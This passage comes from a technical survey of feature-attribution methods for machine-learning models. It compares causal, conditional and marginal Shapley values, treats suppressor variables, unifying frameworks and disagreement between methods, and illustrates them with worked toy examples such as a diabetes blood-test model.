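To estimate PN and PS, FANS collects inputs that satisfy the observed condition, then makes the alternative change to them. It searches for the neighbourhood and the threshold for "changed" that maximize the score. Each feature can get its own neighbourhood, so the scores of two features may describe different sets of inputs. Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods on six image and graph benchmarks. FANS tests only the claim about the model, so it needs no assumption about what confounds the real outcome.

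### When features affect one another

Suppose Ana gets a $10,000 raise and uses $5,000 of it to pay off debt. Her score rises by 30 points because of her higher income and by another 20 because of her lower debt. Marginal filling attributes only the 30 points to income, because it changes the income input without changing the debt input.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, want to count all 50. They compute Shapley values for

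v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention takes place in the world, and the unknown features respond as the causal graph says they would. This is still a claim about the model's output, but we can no longer test it just by running the model. The disagreement with Janzing and colleagues is therefore over which intervention to study. They would agree about the result of either one.

In the copy example, the scores depend on what setting x₂ to 1 does to x₁. If x₂ causes x₁, x₁ also becomes 1, so v(x₂ known) = 1 and the scores are (¼, ¼). If x₁ causes x₂, or a hidden variable causes both, x₁ is unaffected, so v(x₂ known) = ½ and the scores are (½, 0).

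| Shapley values at (1, 1) | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (½, 0) | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |
| Conditional | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) | (¼, ¼) |
| Causal | (½, 0) | (¼, ¼) | (½, 0) |
| Asymmetric | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | (¼, ¼) |

Causal Shapley values also split each feature's score into a direct effect, through the model's use of that feature, and an indirect effect, through the feature's influence on other features. When x₂ causes x₁, the ¼ for x₁ is all direct and the ¼ for x₂ is all indirect.

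The last row of the table shows asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal by Frye and colleagues. The method uses conditional filling but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ always comes first and gets all the credit. When two features share a hidden cause, neither has to come first, so the method gives the ordinary conditional scores. Heskes and colleagues object that these scores credit x₂ with an effect it doesn't have.

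Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using a model based on decision trees. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave similar explanations for both days, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric values attributed the predictions mainly to the season. Causal values attributed them to both temperature and season, and the explanations differed between the two days because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues think people would find the causal explanations more natural, citing psychological research on how people compare events with what is normal, but they had not tested this on users.

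Causal Shapley values don't require a complete causal graph. The user groups the features, puts the groups in causal order, and says whether the features within each group are related through a hidden cause or by affecting one another. In the bicycle example, the calendar came before the weather. The method then needs estimates of how later features respond to changes in earlier ones. Heskes and colleagues made these estimates by assuming a multivariate normal distribution.

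Asymmetric Shapley values are sensitive to mistakes in the causal graph. When the hallway light is on, each switch has an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. Suppose someone adds an arrow of strength zero from the first switch to the second. The switches work as before, but the calculation must now add the first switch before the second, so their asymmetric values become 0 and ½. Their causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

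Sun and colleagues trace this problem to the ordering rule, under which a cause that always comes before its effect never gets credit for what the two do together. Their method, DAG-SHAP, scores the graph's arrows instead of the features. If x₁ affects x₂ and the model uses both, there are three arrows: x₁ → x₂, x₁ → output and x₂ → output. The method fixes the value that passes along one arrow at a time, and x₁ → x₂ must come before x₂ → output, which leaves three possible orders. A feature's score is the total for the arrows that leave it, averaged over these orders.

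In the hallway with the useless extra arrow, DAG-SHAP gives 1/6 to the first switch and 1/3 to the second. These scores are closer to the correct 1/4 each than the asymmetric scores are, but the arrow still affects them. In the copy example, DAG-SHAP agrees with the asymmetric scores whenever one bit causes the other. If x₂ causes x₁, it gives all the credit to x₂, because x₁ adds nothing of its own. Someone using these scores to check which columns the software reads would wrongly conclude that it reads x₂ and not x₁, when the reverse is true.

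Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on artificial data with four features, two of which affected the other two. For a neural network, DAG-SHAP's average error was 6.8, compared with 19.8 for marginal, 58.8 for causal and 78.9 for asymmetric Shapley values. It also had the smallest error on two real income datasets. However, they calculated the reference scores by splitting each cause into separate copies, one for each arrow in the causal graph, and adding up the copies' scores. This assumes that credit belongs to arrows, so the results show that the algorithm computes what it is supposed to, but not whether a feature's credit should be defined that way. DAG-SHAP also needs a known causal graph without hidden common causes among the features.

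### Learning the graph, or doing without it

Most people who want an explanation don't have a causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that learns one from the data with a standard procedure, the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection when the two are independent given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many arrows as the remaining pattern allows. It can't always determine every direction. For example, if two bits are always equal, the data look the same whichever one causes the other. PC also assumes no hidden confounders.

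Causal SHAP uses this graph twice. It fills in missing features using linear regressions that follow the arrows. It also multiplies each feature's score by that feature's share of the estimated causal effects on the real outcome, then rescales all the scores so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on simulated patients whose lung cancer risk depended on smoking and stress. Both also made the patients drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. Causal SHAP gave smoking a score of 5.35, close to the reference score of 5.22 from running SHAP on only the features that directly cause cancer.

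KernelSHAP gives coffee a score of 1.95, which suggests that the model used coffee, because KernelSHAP's marginal filling gives 0 to any feature the model ignores. Ng and colleagues call this score a misattribution, which it would be as an outcome claim. Causal SHAP hides the model's use of coffee because it gives 0 to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, even one that drives the prediction. Yet its scores add up to the model's prediction, so they mix the model claim with the outcome claim and aren't a reliable guide to either.

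Ng and colleagues compared Causal SHAP with other methods on real medical data. They added features in each method's order of importance and measured how well the model separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome, against 0.8589 for the next best method, and 0.6271 against 0.6263 for colorectal cancer. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.02, so these leads are very weak evidence that Causal SHAP is better. The test also favors features that help the model predict, whether or not they cause the disease.

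*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (2025) takes a different route and measures causal influence on an image classifier in bits. It starts from "information flow", a quantity that describes how much the output reveals about some of the pixels when we set those pixels and all the others by intervention. This is hard to calculate. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, it equals the conditional mutual information

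I(selected pixels; output | remaining pixels)

and trains a network to choose the patches that maximise this. Unlike the average causal effect, the measure handles the hallway light correctly, giving each switch 1 bit.

The proof requires that the selected and remaining pixels have no hidden common cause, but in photographs they nearly always have one. Neighbouring pixels match because they show the same object, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues use as their example of a hidden common cause. The copy example shows how conditional mutual information and information flow can then differ. If a hidden variable sets both bits and the model is f = x₁, knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁, so the conditional mutual information is 0. But if we fix x₂ by intervention, x₁ can still be 0 or 1 and determines the output, so the information flow is 1 bit.

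The experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. They compared methods by how often the classifier's prediction stayed the same when it was given only the selected patches. This is a useful check on the claim about the model, but it doesn't test whether the formula still measures causal influence when pixels share a cause.

### Effects on the real outcome

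Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, address the outcome claim directly. The user first names some actions, such as giving a borrower a savings account, a repayment plan or a debt adviser. For each set of actions S, the value function is the expected real outcome if someone with these characteristics received those actions:

v(S) = E[outcome under the actions in S | X = x]

Shapley values then divide the combined effect of all the actions among them. An action's Causal Attribution Score is the absolute value of its Shapley value divided by the sum of these absolute values, so the scores add up to 1. The scores don't show whether an action raised or lowered the outcome. If one of two actions adds 10 points to the outcome and the other subtracts 10, each scores ½. Georgiades and Varnava say that anyone choosing an action should look at the original signed effects.

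CAS assumes that the data include every confounder of the actions and the outcome, and that people with similar characteristics received different actions. Georgiades and Varnava tested it on eight simulated datasets with three actions, where they knew the true scores. Its average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for measuring each action's effect separately and 0.213 for using the same average effects for everyone. The advantage over separate effects grew when the actions interacted strongly and disappeared when they didn't interact. CAS identified the most important action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 78% for separate effects, so the gain is small for someone who only wants to know which action matters most.

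They also applied a related score to two real datasets, one on retirement savings plans and one from an experiment that offered unemployed people in Pennsylvania a bonus for finding work. This score shows which characteristics explain differences in the effect between people. In Pennsylvania, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but 2nd for explaining differences in the estimated effect of the bonus. This doesn't imply that changing the number of dependents would alter anything. The comparison shows that the two questions have different answers, but it can't confirm the second answer because the true ranking is unknown.

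FADO, from Flaxman and colleagues, doesn't ask the user to name an action or draw a graph. For each feature, it estimates

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / standard deviation of Y

where +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's average. Flaxman and colleagues generated artificial datasets from 11 families of causal models, so they knew or could simulate every effect. They then trained a neural network to predict the effects from the table alone. Given a new table, the network estimates all the effects in one pass.

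When the data can't distinguish between several causal models, FADO in effect averages their values of τ, weighted by how common each model was in its training. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and τ is 1 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. If both models were equally common in training, the best estimate under FADO's training objective is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases.

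On new datasets from the same kinds of models, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects when the relationships were polynomial, compared with 0.50 for SHAP. The correlation fell to 0.83 with hidden confounders and 0.79 for linear models with normally distributed noise, where the direction of the arrows generally can't be determined. SHAP scored about 0.5 in both cases. These tests favour FADO because the same simulators produced its training data. Flaxman and colleagues therefore compared its estimates with the results of 124 real randomised trials. The correlation was 0.85, but CausalPFN, a method designed to estimate the effect of one known treatment, reached 0.96.

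FADO did much worse in a test based on a marketing experiment, in which a company randomly chose which customers received an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing this column can't make anyone visit the website, but FADO gave it an effect of 1.03. It gave the e-mail, the only thing the company had randomised, an effect of −0.01. Anyone who knew what the columns meant would have removed the copy before starting, but FADO's input doesn't include that information.

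## When do the four approaches agree, and when do they differ?

Gradients, feature removal, information and causal effects can give different scores even when the model only subtracts one number from another. Suppose a doctor uses a blood test for diabetes, and some patients ignore the instruction to skip breakfast. Diabetes raises the reading by 1, and so does breakfast. Half of the patients have diabetes and half have eaten, and the two are unrelated. If y and d are fair coins with the values 0 and 1, then

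x₁ = y + d (the reading)

x₂ = d (breakfast)

f = x₁ − x₂

The model f subtracts the effect of breakfast from the reading, which leaves y, so the model is always right. Breakfast is therefore a suppressor variable, like an applicant's spending since payday in the banking example. The breakfast example simplifies one in Martin and Haufe's *cc-Shapley* (2026), where diabetes raises blood glucose by 40 units and an average breakfast raises it by 24.

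There are four kinds of patient, all equally common:

| Diabetes (y) | Reading (x₁) | Breakfast (x₂) | Output (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Carla has a reading of 1 and hasn't eaten, so her input is (1, 0). The model outputs 1, and she does have diabetes. Here is how much the reading and the breakfast matter, according to each approach:

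| Explanation | Reading | Breakfast | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | Nothing |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | A baseline |
| Integrated Gradients, average patient (1, ½) as baseline | 0 | ½ | The average input |
| Shapley values, marginal filling | 0 | ½ | A sample of inputs |
| Shapley values, conditional filling | ¼ | ¼ | How the features vary together |
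| Information about diabetes, feature alone | ½ bit | 0 bits | Data that include diagnoses |
| Information about diabetes, other feature known | 1 bit | ½ bit | Data that include diagnoses |
| Effect on the output of raising the input by 1 | +1 | −1 | Nothing |
| Effect on diabetes of raising the feature by 1 | 0 | 0 | A causal graph |

The gradient describes how the output would change if one number on Carla's form changed. A higher reading would raise the output, and a "yes" to breakfast would lower it. Because the model is linear, the slopes are the same for every patient.

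Integrated Gradients compares Carla with a baseline patient, so her scores depend on which baseline is used. If the baseline is a healthy patient who hasn't eaten, (0, 0), only the reading differs, so it gets all the credit. If the baseline is the average patient, with a reading of 1 and a breakfast value of ½, the reading gets no credit because Carla's is also 1, and breakfast gets all of it. Her score for breakfast is then +½, although the slope is −1, because she has eaten less than average.

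For Shapley values, the two ways of filling in missing features give these value functions:

| Filling | v(nothing known) | v(reading known) | v(breakfast known) | v(both known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

They differ in one entry. If we know only that Carla hasn't eaten, marginal filling takes a reading from a random patient. The reading is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the model's output averages 1. But this average includes the input (2, 0), which is impossible because no patient with an empty stomach has a reading of 2. The model's output for that input is 2, which no real patient gets. Conditional filling uses only patients who haven't eaten. Their readings are 0 or 1 equally often, so the output averages ½.

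The impossible input causes most of this gap. If we drop (2, 0) and keep the other marginal weights, the average is ⅔. The rest of the gap arises because a reading of 1 is twice as common as a reading of 0 among all patients, but equally common among those who haven't eaten. The other marginal filling for Carla, which keeps her reading and draws a random breakfast, gives (1, 0) or (1, 1), and both are possible. For some of the other patients, marginal filling also creates (0, 1), a patient who has eaten but has a reading of 0, and the model outputs −1.

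With conditional filling, neither fact about Carla changes the chance of diabetes by itself. A reading of 1 could come from diabetes or breakfast, and an empty stomach leaves the chance at ½. Together, the two facts raise it to 1. Because the whole increase comes from the combination, the Shapley formula splits it evenly between them.

The information figures are averages over all patients. A reading of 0 or 2 determines the diagnosis, but half of patients have a reading of 1, which gives no information about it, so the reading alone gives ½ bit. Once breakfast is known, the reading always determines the diagnosis and gives 1 bit. Breakfast alone gives no information, but it determines the diagnosis when the reading is 1, so it adds ½ bit to the reading.

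People often turn local scores into a global ranking by averaging their absolute values. For the same model and patients, marginal filling gives each feature an average of ½, so they tie, while conditional filling gives ⅜ to the reading and ⅛ to breakfast, which ranks the reading first.

### Should breakfast get any credit?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should credit a suppressor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By this standard, only the reading can be important in the diabetes model, even though the model uses two features.

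They give the example of a disease that is equally common in men and women and has a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A clinician who learns that sex was important for the prediction may wrongly conclude that it influences who gets the disease. A clinician who already knows that it doesn't may wrongly reject the model.

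A suppressor's score can be large. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a linear classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor that share noise. In the best possible classifier, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

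where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise. For one of the settings they plot (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the ratio is −1.01. Anyone who ranked the features by the size of their weights would put the suppressor first.

The gradient, LIME and Shapley values with either kind of filling all credited the suppressor in this analysis. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. An older method, Pattern, gave the suppressor zero because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the diabetes example, this covariance is ¼ for the reading and 0 for breakfast. Wilming and colleagues point out that all the methods that ignored the suppressor use the correlations in the training data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025),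 in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this approach to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's. Benchmarks that contain suppressors test whether explanation methods also credit them in larger models.

Mistaking a suppressor for evidence can also lead to bad decisions about models. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as race, it may be using race to predict performance, or it may be removing an effect of race from another feature, which would make its output less dependent on race. Haufe and colleagues argue that the weight alone can't show which of these is happening. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions can't distinguish an image model that uses a watermark as a clue to the answer from one that corrects for it. If the watermark disappears,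 the first model may fail, while the second may work as well as before. The diabetes model is of the second kind, and would still be right about every patient if they all skipped breakfast.

The argument for crediting breakfast is that the model uses it. According to Chen and colleagues, an explanation that is true to the model credits the features the model refers to, and f refers to breakfast. Another common standard is predictive power. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* describes a consensus that a feature's importance should at least be related to the predictive power it provides. Breakfast also meets this standard. Without it, the best possible model is right about everyone with a reading of 0 or 2 but has to guess for the rest, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. If a hospital stopped asking about breakfast because its score was zero,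 it would misdiagnose a quarter of its patients.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can be useful for debugging. They object that the features are correlated, so nobody can change one without changing the other. That is true of patients, but the software's inputs can be changed separately. If a nurse ticks the wrong box for breakfast, the reading stays the same and Carla's diagnosis flips.

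Requiring an association also excludes too much. In the hallway with two switches, neither switch has any association with the light by itself, yet the two together control it completely. Wilming and colleagues consider such perfect cancellation rather irrelevant in practice, though they also say that images may carry information only in the relations between pixels. Martin and Haufe go further and argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. (The example they use, the product of two 0/1 coins, doesn't actually show this. Learning that one coin is 1 raises the chance that the product is 1 from ¼ to ½, so each coin is informative alone. The hallway light does show it.)

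We would like a score that credits the switches but not breakfast. Information can't provide one, because a switch and breakfast both carry 0 bits alone and more than 0 once the other feature is known. The switches cause the light to go on, whereas diabetes and breakfast are separate causes of the reading and become related only when we look at patients with the same reading. Among patients with a reading of 1, the ones with diabetes are exactly those who haven't eaten. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like the reading, a collider, and they call the relation that appears when we hold it fixed collider bias.

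Martin and Haufe remove this bias by intervening on the other features instead of observing them. Their cc-Shapley values use the Shapley formula, but the contribution of feature i to a set S is

E[Y | Xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

If we set everyone's reading to 1, for example by writing that number on every form, breakfast no longer gives any information about diabetes. Its contribution is 0 whether or not S includes the reading. The reading still contributes, because a reading of 1 in a patient we have kept from eating indicates diabetes. Carla's cc-Shapley values are therefore ¼ for the reading and 0 for breakfast. In the hallway, each switch gets ¼ when the light is on, so the method distinguishes the two cases.

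The method has three drawbacks. Carla's scores add up to only ¼, although knowing both features raises her chance of diabetes by ½. It also needs a causal graph with no hidden confounders. Finally, a breakfast score of 0 would mislead the hospital deciding which questions to keep.

The two sides agree on how to calculate the scores in Carla's table but disagree about what a score should mean. Giving breakfast a score is right for someone who wants to know what the software reads, such as a developer looking for unused columns, but wrong for someone who wants to know what is related to diabetes. Haufe and colleagues have good reason to worry that people mistake the first kind of score for the second, but that is a reason to label scores clearly. Counting an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome would also hide the hallway switches.

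### Results that connect the families

Some of the scores in Carla's table agree because the model is linear. In a linear model, changing a feature by a given amount changes the output by that amount times the feature's weight, whatever the other features are. With a baseline x′, feature i therefore gets the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) from Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Shapley values with missing features fixed at the baseline, and the slope times the distance from the baseline. Marginal filling gives the same result as using the average input as the baseline. These methods disagree about a linear model only when they use different baselines.

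When the model isn't linear, the gradient is still the limit of ever smaller perturbations. Larger changes give different results wherever the function bends, and the methods then diverge even if they share a baseline. Take

f = x₁² × x₂

at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1, and neither feature can raise it alone.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
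| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

Occlusion gives each feature the full joint effect. Shapley values depend only on whether each feature is present (1) or absent (0), so the square doesn't affect them, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Integrated Gradients also depends on the values between 0 and 1, which squaring does change, so it gives x₁ twice as much as x₂.

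A Taylor expansion makes this kind of comparison possible for a wide class of models. It writes the output as the baseline output plus effects that involve one feature and effects that involve several:

f(x) = f(x′) + Σ φ(j) + Σ I(S)

where φ(j) is the effect of feature j alone and I(S) is the joint effect of the features in S. Deng and colleagues report a proof that 14 attribution methods all calculate a feature's score as a weighted sum of these effects:

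aᵢ = Σ wᵢ,ⱼ φ(j) + Σ wᵢ,S I(S)

The methods include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, several rules for relevance propagation, occlusion and Shapley values. They differ only in the weights w, which determine how much of each effect a feature receives. Completeness requires the shares of each joint effect to add up to 1, which rules out the first two methods in the table but allows both of the last two.

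Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are nevertheless closely related. In the 1970s, economists extended the Shapley value to goods that come in continuous amounts. Sarpong and Commey show that this extension, the Aumann–Shapley value, has the same formula as Integrated Gradients. One way to see why is to cut each feature into equal pieces and add the pieces in random order. Each piece's score is its average contribution, and a feature's score is the sum of its pieces' scores.

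With one piece per feature, this is the ordinary Shapley value, and x₁ gets ½ in the example above. With two pieces per feature, the pieces can be added in six orders, and the average score for x₁ is 7/12, or about 0.58. As the pieces get smaller, a random order raises both features at nearly the same rate, so the path from the baseline to the input approaches a straight line. The score for x₁ then approaches ⅔, its score under Integrated Gradients.

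The two methods agree exactly if the function contains only sums and products in which no feature appears more than once per product. Along the straight path from 0 to 1, a product of k features has the slope αᵏ⁻¹ with respect to each of them, and

∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = 1/k

which is also the Shapley share. We can write the rules of Ben's two banks this way, with a for the account and g for the guarantor: a × g for the AND bank and a + g − a × g for the OR bank. Integrated Gradients therefore gives ½ to each feature at both, like the Shapley value.

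The removal framework of Covert and colleagues connects methods from the perturbation and information families. It defines each of its 26 methods by three choices: removal, behaviour and summary. They also tried more than 60 new combinations of these choices. Here is what some existing combinations give for the diabetes model:

| Example of a method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary | Reading, breakfast |
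|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed value (here, the average) | Carla's output | Remove one feature | 0, ½ |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | Carla's output | Shapley value | 0, ½ |
| SHAP as first defined | Conditional | Carla's output | Shapley value | ¼, ¼ |
| PredDiff | Conditional | Carla's output | Remove one feature | ½, ½ |
| SAGE as first defined | Conditional | Log loss over all patients | Shapley value | ¾, ¼ bits |
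| Conditional permutation test | Conditional | Log loss over all patients | Remove one feature | 1, ½ bits |

The last row matches the figures for information when the other feature is known, as it should for an ideal model like f. PredDiff and the conditional permutation test differ only in the second choice, and so do SHAP and SAGE.

Gradients aren't part of this framework, since a tiny change to a feature doesn't remove it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, instead bring gradient and perturbation methods together as ways of approximating a complicated function f by a linear function g. Each method generates altered versions of the input and looks for the g that minimises

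E[loss(f, g)]

over those versions. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning which altered inputs they use, and in the loss, which measures how badly g fits. Some require g to match the outputs of f. Others require it to match the slopes:

loss = ‖∇f − ∇g‖²

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over random noise, fits the framework because a linear function has constant slopes, and the constant that best matches a varying slope in squared error is its average. The last column of the table gives each method's score in the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, using zero as the baseline for methods that need one.

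| Method | How it alters the input | What g must match | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise (standard deviation 1 here) | Slopes | 0.16 |
| C-LIME | Adds the same noise | Outputs | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | Scales all features by a factor just below 1 | Slopes | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales all features by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes | 1 |
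| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Outputs | 1 |
| LIME | Switches off random sets, with weights that fall with distance | Outputs | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | Switches off random sets, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 1 |

C-LIME, a version of LIME that uses continuous noise, gets the same score as SmoothGrad without calculating a derivative. With normally distributed noise, fitting a line to the outputs gives the same answer, on average, as averaging the slopes. Unlike SmoothGrad, C-LIME also works on models without useful derivatives. For this function, the neighbourhood matters more than whether a method uses gradients, because methods that stay close to x = 2 cover only the flat part of the function, while those that go back to zero include the part where it rises.

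Some methods, including guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, don't fit. Guided backpropagation's lack of fit is consistent with the evidence that it partly reconstructs the image. But not fitting doesn't prove that a method is bad, since DeepLIFT often gives results close to those of Integrated Gradients, which does fit.

Based on this framework, Han and colleagues propose checking that the explanation recovers f when f is itself linear. For Carla, the gradient recovers the weights, 1 and −1. KernelSHAP with a zero baseline gives (1, 0), because her breakfast value is already 0 and switching it off changes nothing. This counts against KernelSHAP only if we want the model's formula. If we want to know how Carla's actual values produced her output, (1, 0) is a reasonable answer.

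Deng and colleagues treat fitting more frameworks as a sign that a method is theoretically sound, though not as a guarantee that it is faithful in practice. By their count, Shapley values fit five of the seven frameworks and Integrated Gradients fits four. This seems to be weak evidence of soundness because the frameworks overlap. Any Shapley value based on removing features will fit both the game-theoretic framework and the removal framework, so the second match adds little evidence.

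### What the model can't supply

All of these results concern ways of summarising f or a value function built from it. The Taylor account does not cover suppressors. The formula x₁ − x₂ contains no joint effects, so the 14 methods can differ on it only through their baselines and how they treat effects of single features. Yet the reading and breakfast are useful for diagnosing Carla only in combination, and no expansion of f can reveal that joint effect because it is in the data.

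Shapley values depend on the data as well as the model. Suppose the clinic starts turning away everyone who has eaten. The software, Carla's form and her gradient stay the same, but the average breakfast value is now 0 and the average reading is ½. Her marginal Shapley values therefore change from (0, ½) to (½, 0), and her conditional values also become (½, 0), so breakfast loses all its credit.

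We can also keep the patients and change the model. The formula (x₁ − x₂)² gives the right diagnosis for all four kinds of patient, just as x₁ − x₂ does. Carla's gradient doubles to (2, −2). Her marginal Shapley values become (−¼, ¾) because the impossible input (2, 0) now has an output of 4. Her conditional values are still (¼, ¼).

Conditional scores also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they included body-mass index in the explanation, it got a score even though the model didn't use it, and the other features' scores shrank. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could help reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though simpler correlation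 checks can also do this.

Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, measure associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arise. This is too strict for claims about effects on the model's output, but it is right for claims about effects on the real outcome, which need such assumptions even when the data are complete.

Suppose a shop's costs, x₂, are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its revenue, x₁, is its costs plus a markup that is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the costs. Its profit is y = x₁ − x₂. A table of the shop's figures has the same four rows as the table of patients, in the same proportions, and the same model predicts y perfectly, so every score that depends only on the model and the data is identical in the two cases. But raising the shop's revenue by 1 while its costs stay the same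 raises its profit by 1, whereas raising a patient's blood sugar reading by 1 doesn't give them diabetes.

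## Which methods find the right features when the answer is known?

Attribution methods gave Carla several different explanations of a single diagnosis. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens in practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought that the scores couldn't be compared across methods.

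Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures for comparing two attributions:

- Feature agreement: the share of the top k features that both lists contain
- Rank agreement: the share that both lists contain in the same position
- Sign agreement: the share that both lists contain with the same sign
- Signed rank agreement: the share with the same position and the same sign
- Rank correlation: how similar the two orderings of all the features are
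- Pairwise rank agreement: the share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order

Suppose one method ranks Ana's features in the order income, debt, account, and another ranks them in the order account, income, debt. For the top three, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Pairwise rank agreement is ⅓, because only one of the three pairs, income and debt, is in the same order in both rankings.

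The study compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. It used records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset, with 7 features), German loan applications (20 features), news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which agreed well with each other. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement for the top five looked better, but any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three, so this measure can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

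On news sentences, where each word is a feature, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The highest and lowest agreement were both on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which switched the same superpixels on and off, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding.

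In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. They simulated outcomes as the sum of separate effects from 12 features, trained neural networks on them, and correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so the choice of baseline matters much less. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline, DeepLIFT and the Shapley methods all did well. The plain gradient did badly, with correlations scattered around zero for continuous features. This was inevitable for linear effects, because the slope is the same in every case and can't track how a feature's contribution varies between cases.

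They then used 20 features, only ten of which had any effect, and tested whether each method ranked those ten above the others. The gradient had come near the bottom on the previous question, but on this one it was nearly perfect for linear effects. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline did noticeably worse, because it gives an important feature a score near zero for anyone whose value is close to the average. These simulated features were independent and didn't interact, so baselines may explain less of the disagreement on real data.

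### Deleting the top-ranked features

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test attributions against the model. The deletion test replaces an input's features with a filler value, from highest-scoring to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. An attribution counts as better if the output falls faster. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, looking for a faster rise in the output instead.

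The deletion test closely resembles some of the methods it is used to evaluate. The fall in output after the first deletion is that feature's occlusion score, so no ranking can beat occlusion at the first step if the test and occlusion use the same filler for deleted features. Fong and Vedaldi's mask search is even closer to the test because it searches for a few deletions that lower the output.

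Results also depend on how many features the test deletes. Suppose a bank gives applicants 1 point for having an account, a guarantor or both, and 0.4 points for living at the same address for years. Ben has all three. Occlusion gives his account and guarantor 0 each and his address 0.4, so the address ranks first. Shapley values give the account and guarantor ½ each and the address 0.4, so the address ranks last. Deleting the top-ranked feature lowers Ben's score more under occlusion's ranking (0.4 against 0), but deleting the top two lowers it more under the Shapley ranking (1 against 0.4).

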